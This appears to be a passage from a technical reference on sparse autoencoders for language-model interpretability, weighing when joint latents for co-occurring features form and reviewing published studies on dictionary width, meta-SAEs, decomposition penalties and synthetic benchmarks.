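The toy experiments by Bolik and colleagues, described earlier, are a good test because their features co-occur only by chance. For any two of these features, separate latents have a combined L0 of 0.40. Three exclusive latents lower this to 0.36 but need 0.07 more bits per input. Joint latents for these pairs would therefore result from the sparsity penalty alone.

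With ten features, the overlap between the latents active on a pair and those active on its two features alone was mostly above 0.8. If complete joint latents caused the whole shortfall from 1, at most about 9 of the 45 pairs would have one. The true number is probably lower, because in the narrower SAEs some of the single features' latents switched off on the pair without a new one replacing them. Bolik and colleagues suspect that hedging caused this.

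The larger versions are less informative about joint latents. With 100 features, an input contains 20 on average, and only about one of the 15 million training inputs would contain exactly two. The test therefore used inputs that the SAE had almost never seen. Another version has up to 10,000 latents and 500 features, which form 124,750 pairs. Even if every spare latent were a joint latent, only about 8% of the pairs would have one, which would barely change the average overlap.

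Chance co-occurrence alone can produce a joint latent, as in the experiment with four features and eight latents, but these results suggest that this rarely happens in practice.

Neither count predicts a joint latent for "yellow shovel" in the experiment with adjectives, because the phrase is rare and its two words are probably not strongly associated. Yet adding adjectives switched off many of the noun's latents. Broader conjunctions, such as any noun that follows an adjective, would be common enough to get their own latents, and these could account for some of the change. Among the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had an encoder reading near zero on the noun. An encoder row of (1, −1) would give that reading when both features are present, but so would a feature that had faded.

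### Which count to use when looking for the model's features

Joint frequency predicts what an SAE is likely to contain better than lift does, because the usual penalties depend on joint frequency. But when a frequent pair has a lift near 1, its joint latent is weak evidence that the *language model* represents the pair. The sparsity penalty is enough to explain the latent, and the pair contains no regularity for the model to have learned.

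A high lift is better evidence that the pair is worth representing as a unit. If two features occur together far more often than they would by chance, something in the text connects them, and a model could predict text better by using that connection. But lift measures co-occurrence in the text, and the model may still represent the two features separately. An SAE could then reduce both the penalty and the number of bits by merging them, so even when lift is high, a joint latent may not reflect how the model represents the pair.

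A low lift doesn't rule out a real conjunction either. A model might need to respond differently when two independent features occur together, as "not" changes the effect of the word that follows it. The model would then need to detect the combination, as in Barlow's argument about counting, and might add a component for it, which neither count would reveal.

Lift is also unreliable for rare features. If two features each occur once in a million tokens and happen to occur on the same token, their measured lift is a million. That one coincidence saves only 20 bits, fewer than the 29 needed just to name two existing columns. Weighting $\log_2\ell$ by the number of co-occurrences is therefore safer than ranking pairs by lift.

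Either count can be wrong when measured from an SAE's own latents. If a joint latent fires in place of the latents for A and B, those two never fire together, and their measured lift is zero. In the running example, they fire on 485 and 185 tokens. One has to add back the joint latent's 15 tokens to recover the true frequencies and the lift of 1.5.

The weighted lift is the better first filter for separating the model's features from artifacts of the penalty, because it at least removes pairs that co-occur by chance. The remaining pairs still need a test on the model itself, such as measuring the extra component.

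## What dictionaries trained on language models show

When researchers widen a dictionary, the new slots can go to features the narrower one lacked or to joint latents for features it already had. The break-even frequency predicts how the slots divide between these two uses. Nobody can count either kind directly in a language model, but several groups have compared dictionaries of different widths or decomposed individual latents. As before, any arithmetic without a named source is this reference's own.

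### What a wider dictionary adds

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling in width from 768 to 98,304 latents. For every latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder column in a smaller one. They called the latent *novel* if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7 and a *reconstruction* latent if it was higher.

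To check this division, they inserted the second SAE's 1,536 latents into the narrowest SAE one at a time and measured the squared error.

| Effect on the squared error | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | 628 | 281 |
| Raises it | 29 | 598 |
| Total | 657 (43%) | 879 (57%) |

Inserting a reconstruction latent into the smaller SAE usually raises the error because that SAE already reconstructs the latent's direction, so the output includes it twice. The novel latents included one for "make sure", whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only 0.35. Inserting all 657 novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%.

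Overall, Bussmann and Leask find that about 35% of latents are novel and 65% are reconstruction latents. Most of the added slots may still go to new directions, because keeping a version of every old latent would fill half of a dictionary twice as wide. In the first doubling, 768 of the 879 reconstruction latents could be such versions. The 768 added slots would then hold 657 novel latents and only 111 finer or combined versions of old ones, so about 86% of the added slots would go to new directions. With 35% novel latents, the figure would be 70%.

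They also built stitched dictionaries. Starting from the narrowest SAE, they went through the larger ones in order and added only the latents whose similarity to everything collected so far was below 0.7. The sizes of these dictionaries give a rough share of novel latents at greater widths:

| Widths of the SAEs added | Latents in those SAEs | Novel latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
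| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

(This assumes that the stitched dictionaries with 10,485 and 40,214 latents stopped at the SAEs with 12,288 and 49,152.)

The base case predicts that joint latents take a growing share. Each added latent lowered the squared error by an average of 0.00065 between the two narrowest SAEs and 0.0000014 between the two widest. All eight SAEs had the same L1 coefficient, so the break-even frequency should have fallen several hundredfold. The novel share fell from 43% to 40%, which is consistent with the slow growth predicted but too small to count as support, because even two SAEs of the same width match on only 94% of their latents.

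Bussmann and Leask then replaced groups of latents in the smaller SAE with their similar counterparts from the larger one. Most swaps raised the error but lowered the number of active latents, as expected if joint latents were replacing separate ones. Without the swaps, a stitched dictionary of 10,485 latents had 110 active on each token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width. Some of that difference probably comes from novel latents that still overlap, since latents with a similarity just under 0.7 have a lot in common.

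*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports similar results for two SAEs trained on Pythia-410M, with 8,192 and 16,384 latents, but gives no shares. The paper's analysis of two Gemma Scope SAEs required lowering the cut-off to 0.4, so shares from different models aren't directly comparable.

### Why similarity doesn't identify a joint latent

A joint latent for two orthogonal features has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with each of them, just above the 0.7 cutoff for a reconstruction latent. If the pair has an extra component with $\delta^2$ above 0.04, the similarity drops below 0.7 and the latent would count as novel. A joint latent for three features would also count as novel, because its similarity with each is 0.58.

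In the first doubling, few of the novel latents can be joint latents for features that the smaller SAE already had. Inserting a joint latent into the smaller SAE would reconstruct those features twice and raise the error, but only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error when inserted.

For reconstruction latents, we can't tell from the similarity which SAE has the joint latent. If the narrow SAE has merged A and B and the wide one has a latent for each, the similarities are 0.707, the same as when the narrow SAE has the separate latents and the wide one has the joint latent.

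The features that a latent combines may not co-occur. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers described a weekday latent in the narrowest SAE that had become separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the SAE with 49,152 latents. The weekday direction was close to the average of the directions for the days. A token names only one day, so a joint latent could not reduce the number of latents active on a token.

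### Taking decoder directions apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of one of these GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each column, and explained 55% of the variance in the columns.

| Original latent | Some of the parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E |
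| Rugby | sports activities, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android (the operating system) | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The shared structure is real, since four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest columns from an ordinary SAE of about the same size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

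The meta-SAE's decomposition of "Einstein" doesn't show that it is a joint latent. The parts of a pure joint latent would account for its whole column, provided that the meta-SAE had a latent for each part. But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained. For a pair of features of length one, a remainder that large would correspond to $\delta^2 \approx 1.6$, which is more than the squared length of either feature. Either the meta-SAE lacks latents for many of the parts, or most latents contain a substantial component of their own.

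Related features, such as those for the days of the week, could also share a direction without being combinations. The decomposition uses only directions, but a joint latent reduces the number of active latents only if it fires *instead of* the latents for its parts.

The adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues is more informative in this respect because it measures which latents stop firing. They applied each layer's SAE to the activations of earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had ever been active. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. One possible explanation is that a latent for "shovel" fires until information about "yellow" reaches the noun, and a joint latent then replaces it. The result fits equally well with the language model itself removing or weakening the "shovel" feature at that point.

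If joint latents split a feature's occurrences among many latents, wide dictionaries should also be harder to use. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports two relevant tests. The first used the single best latent to detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, and accuracy showed no consistent trend with width. The second disabled up to 50 latents relevant to one class and measured whether this harmed the classifier for that class without harming the others. These scores generally got worse as width increased, but feature splitting and absorption would have the same effect, so the result isn't specific evidence for joint latents.

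### A penalty on latents that decompose

*MetaSAEs* trains the meta-SAE and the main SAE in turn, so that the main SAE can respond to the decomposition. Let $d_i$ be a decoder column of length one and $\hat{d}_i$ the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it. The extra loss for the main SAE is

$$\frac{w}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat{d}_i\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of latents, $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $h$ determines how accurate a reconstruction must be to count. A column that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly adds $w/n$. A column it can't reconstruct at all adds $e^{-1/h}$ times as much.

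One can interpret this as a charge for occupying a slot with a joint latent, although the paper doesn't put it that way. Compared with a latent for a wholly new feature, a perfectly decomposable one incurs an extra

$$\Delta = \frac{w}{n}\bigl(1-e^{-1/h}\bigr).$$

In the TopK formula for equally crowded tokens, this raises the break-even frequency to

$$p_{AB}^* = \frac{p_C(1-r)+\Delta}{r}.$$

The charge doesn't depend on how often the latent fires, so it should eliminate latents for the rarest pairs first. With the paper's preferred settings ($w = 0.3$, $h = 1$ and 20,480 latents), $\Delta$ is $9.3 \times 10^{-6}$. At $r = 0.4$, this raises the threshold by 1 co-occurrence per 43,000 tokens if features have length one, or by 1 per 675 tokens if 64 equally strong features share an activation of length one.

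The SAE can reduce the penalty on similar columns by tilting a joint latent's column away from those of its parts, which keeps the joint latent but worsens reconstruction. The penalty also applies to the columns of real features that have similar directions, such as the days of the week.

### What the penalty changed

As its main measure, *MetaSAEs* uses the correlation between the firing of two latents,

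$$\varphi = \frac{p_{ij}-p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}},$$

and averages its absolute value over all pairs. Here the frequencies are those of latents, not features. The table shows how this average and the squared error changed for SAEs on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, relative to an SAE without the penalty.

| $w$ | $h = 0.3$ | $h = 1$ | $h = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | φ −1.9%, error +2.0% | φ −3.8%, error +3.5% | φ −3.5%, error +1.8% |
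| 0.3 | φ −1.5%, error +5.5% | φ −7.5%, error +9.3% | φ −4.4%, error +5.7% |
| 1.0 | φ +3.8%, error +13.1% | φ +2.8%, error +19.6% | φ +2.6%, error +13.5% |

The best setting lowered the average by 7.5%. Replacing the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% without the penalty.

Interpretability scores rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. The score measures how well a judge model can tell real examples from altered ones using another language model's description of the latent. A score of 0 means the judge did no better than chance, and 1 means it was always right. The improvement was small, and only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary SAE.

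The fall in φ may be smaller than it looks. The paper's baseline averages 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, with a spread of 0.00001. Measured against those four, the fall is about 2.3%. The effect also reverses at $w = 1$ in the table, although the paper describes it as growing steadily with $w$.

It isn't clear that breaking up joint latents should lower φ. In the associated pair from the previous section, each feature is active on 200 of a million tokens, and both are active on 100. With separate latents, φ is about 0.5. With a joint latent and one latent for each feature alone, no two of the three ever fire together, and each φ is about −0.0001. Breaking up this joint latent would therefore raise the average φ. For two independent features, breaking up a joint latent would move φ from slightly negative to zero.

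Neither change would reduce the large positive values, yet the paper reports that the penalty affected those values and hardly affected the negative ones. The penalty may therefore be doing something other than removing joint latents, such as separating latents that fire together because their directions overlap.

The paper's examples support the same conclusion. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fired on "too" whether it meant "excessively" or "also". With the penalty, each sense had its own latent. An SAE on Gemma 2 9B similarly separated baked cookies from browser cookies. But a latent that fires on either sense isn't a joint latent. If the model has one feature for the word and another for the topic, then "cookies" in text about baking is a combination of the two, like "the" in mathematical prose, and the penalty could have created joint latents here.

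The Gemma SAEs had 65,536 latents and weren't fully trained when the researcher compared settings. The effects on φ were small and mixed. The setting that worked best on GPT-2 large raised interpretability scores by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents, but it also raised the squared error by 8.2%. After further training, the SAE with that setting increased the language model's loss by 2.5%, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary SAE.

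### The nearest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to vary the joint frequency of known features and record whether a joint latent forms. Among studies on language models, *PolySAE* (2026) comes closest. It adds terms for pairs of latents to the decoder, so the SAE's output can include an extra component when both fire. The strength of these terms was almost unrelated to how often the two latents fired together ($r = 0.06$), and some strong terms were for pairs that rarely fired together but made sense as combinations. This suggests that joint frequency is a poor guide to which pairs have an extra component. However, a term for a rare pair has little effect on the loss, so its strength after training may be partly random.

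*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) varies the co-occurrence of known features. It reports that its SAE recovers $n$ features only while a measure of their co-occurrence stays below $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1/16 for the 256 features in its experiment. The SAE had 2,048 latents, many more than it needed to give each feature its own. The experiment measured whether the latents matched the features, but it didn't test whether those that failed to match were joint latents.

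Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for joint latents using 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight present at a time. The features formed 128 pairs. In some pairs the features were independent, while in others the second never appeared without the first. Theory for the two-feature case predicts that the best dictionary merges pairs of the second kind.

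Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty, varying its strength, the share of nested pairs and the number of latents. He then trained 3,300 more with a faster method. None of them recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that met his definition of a merged pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in the first 200 SAEs the median feature's best match had an average similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. The share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of features present. Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing.

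A trained SAE can therefore be far from any dictionary considered here, but we can infer little from this about the break-even frequency.

1. The joint frequency never varied. Both features of a pair were present on 1 in 1,024 inputs whether the pair was nested or not. Nesting instead made the second feature rarer, and Plascencia notes that his design can't separate the two effects.
2. The penalty was weak. In the units used here, the strongest was about 0.013, compared with the 0.1 or so estimated for real SAEs.
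3. An SAE can reconstruct any vector in 64 dimensions with 128 latents arranged in opposite pairs, half of them active at a time, without representing a single feature. Between 23% and 48% of the latents were active in the first 200 SAEs, so some of them may have been close to such a solution.
4. Partial merging would barely have counted. Feature strengths ranged from 1 to 2, so one latent can write at most half of the other feature without error. Its similarity to its main feature would then be 0.894, and the definition required 0.9 or less.

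Plascencia also points out that the missing mergers don't prove that training failed to reach the optimum. The theory assumes an ideal encoder, and a one-layer encoder with many features may have a different optimum.

### A test on realistic synthetic data

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has most of what a direct test needs, because users can count exactly how often each pair of its 16,384 features co-occurs. Training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. For each pair, one could check whether some latent fires only when both features are present and writes their sum, then plot the share of pairs with such a latent against joint frequency and, separately, against lift.

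The recommended width of 4,096 would be a poor place to look for joint latents. Even the rarest feature is set to occur on about 1 input in 2,000, and the best missing feature would be more common than that. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a pair must therefore co-occur on at least 1 input in 222. Independent features would each have to be present on about 7% of inputs to co-occur that often, and few features are that common. Feature strengths also vary enough to reduce the average saving by about a quarter. Dictionaries wider than the list of features should contain far more joint latents, and training dictionaries at several widths would show whether the threshold moves as predicted.

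The benchmark's standard scores can't show whether a dictionary has learned joint latents. They match each latent to a single feature, so a joint latent for A and B appears as a latent for A that misses most of A's occurrences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as they allowed more active latents, such misses became less common and false positives became more common. Fewer joint latents would reduce the misses, but so would less absorption or a lower firing threshold.

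Chanin uses the same synthetic data to check whether several benchmarks designed for language models track the true quality of an SAE. Stitching, meta-SAEs and φ could be tested on this data too, by counting how many of the latents they flag are really joint latents.

### Why language models are harder

In a language model, feature frequencies have to be measured independently of the SAE, because a joint latent stops the latents for A and B from firing together. Searching for joint latents among the pairs of latents that fire together most often would therefore miss the clearest cases, and might even show the opposite of the predicted relationship. Correcting the counts requires knowing which latents are joint. A narrower SAE has fewer joint latents, but hedging mixes features in its latents, so its firing rates aren't a reliable measure of feature frequencies either.

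Labelled text would avoid this problem. Researchers could directly count how often "the" occurs in mathematical prose, as Templeton and colleagues counted the names of concepts, and do the same for many pairs with a wide range of joint frequencies. They could then check whether a latent fires only when both parts of a pair occur together, and whether the latents for the separate parts stop firing there. However, the model may not have a feature for each label. If it has a single feature for "the" in mathematical prose, researchers would mistake that feature's latent for a joint latent.

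A test would have to train several SAEs per setting and measure how often a joint latent appears across them, because the latents an SAE learns depend partly on its random initialization. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs that differed only in initialization, and about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Latents that fired often were more likely to recur, although a significant number of the unmatched ones also fired often. The overlap was smaller in wider SAEs and in those with more latents active at once.

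In SAEs without dead latents, joint latents for pairs far below the break-even frequency would be stronger evidence against the formula than missing joint latents for pairs above it. Training may have failed to find the missing ones, as it often did in the toy experiments. If an SAE has dead latents, a joint latent for a pair below the break-even frequency could be taking an empty slot.
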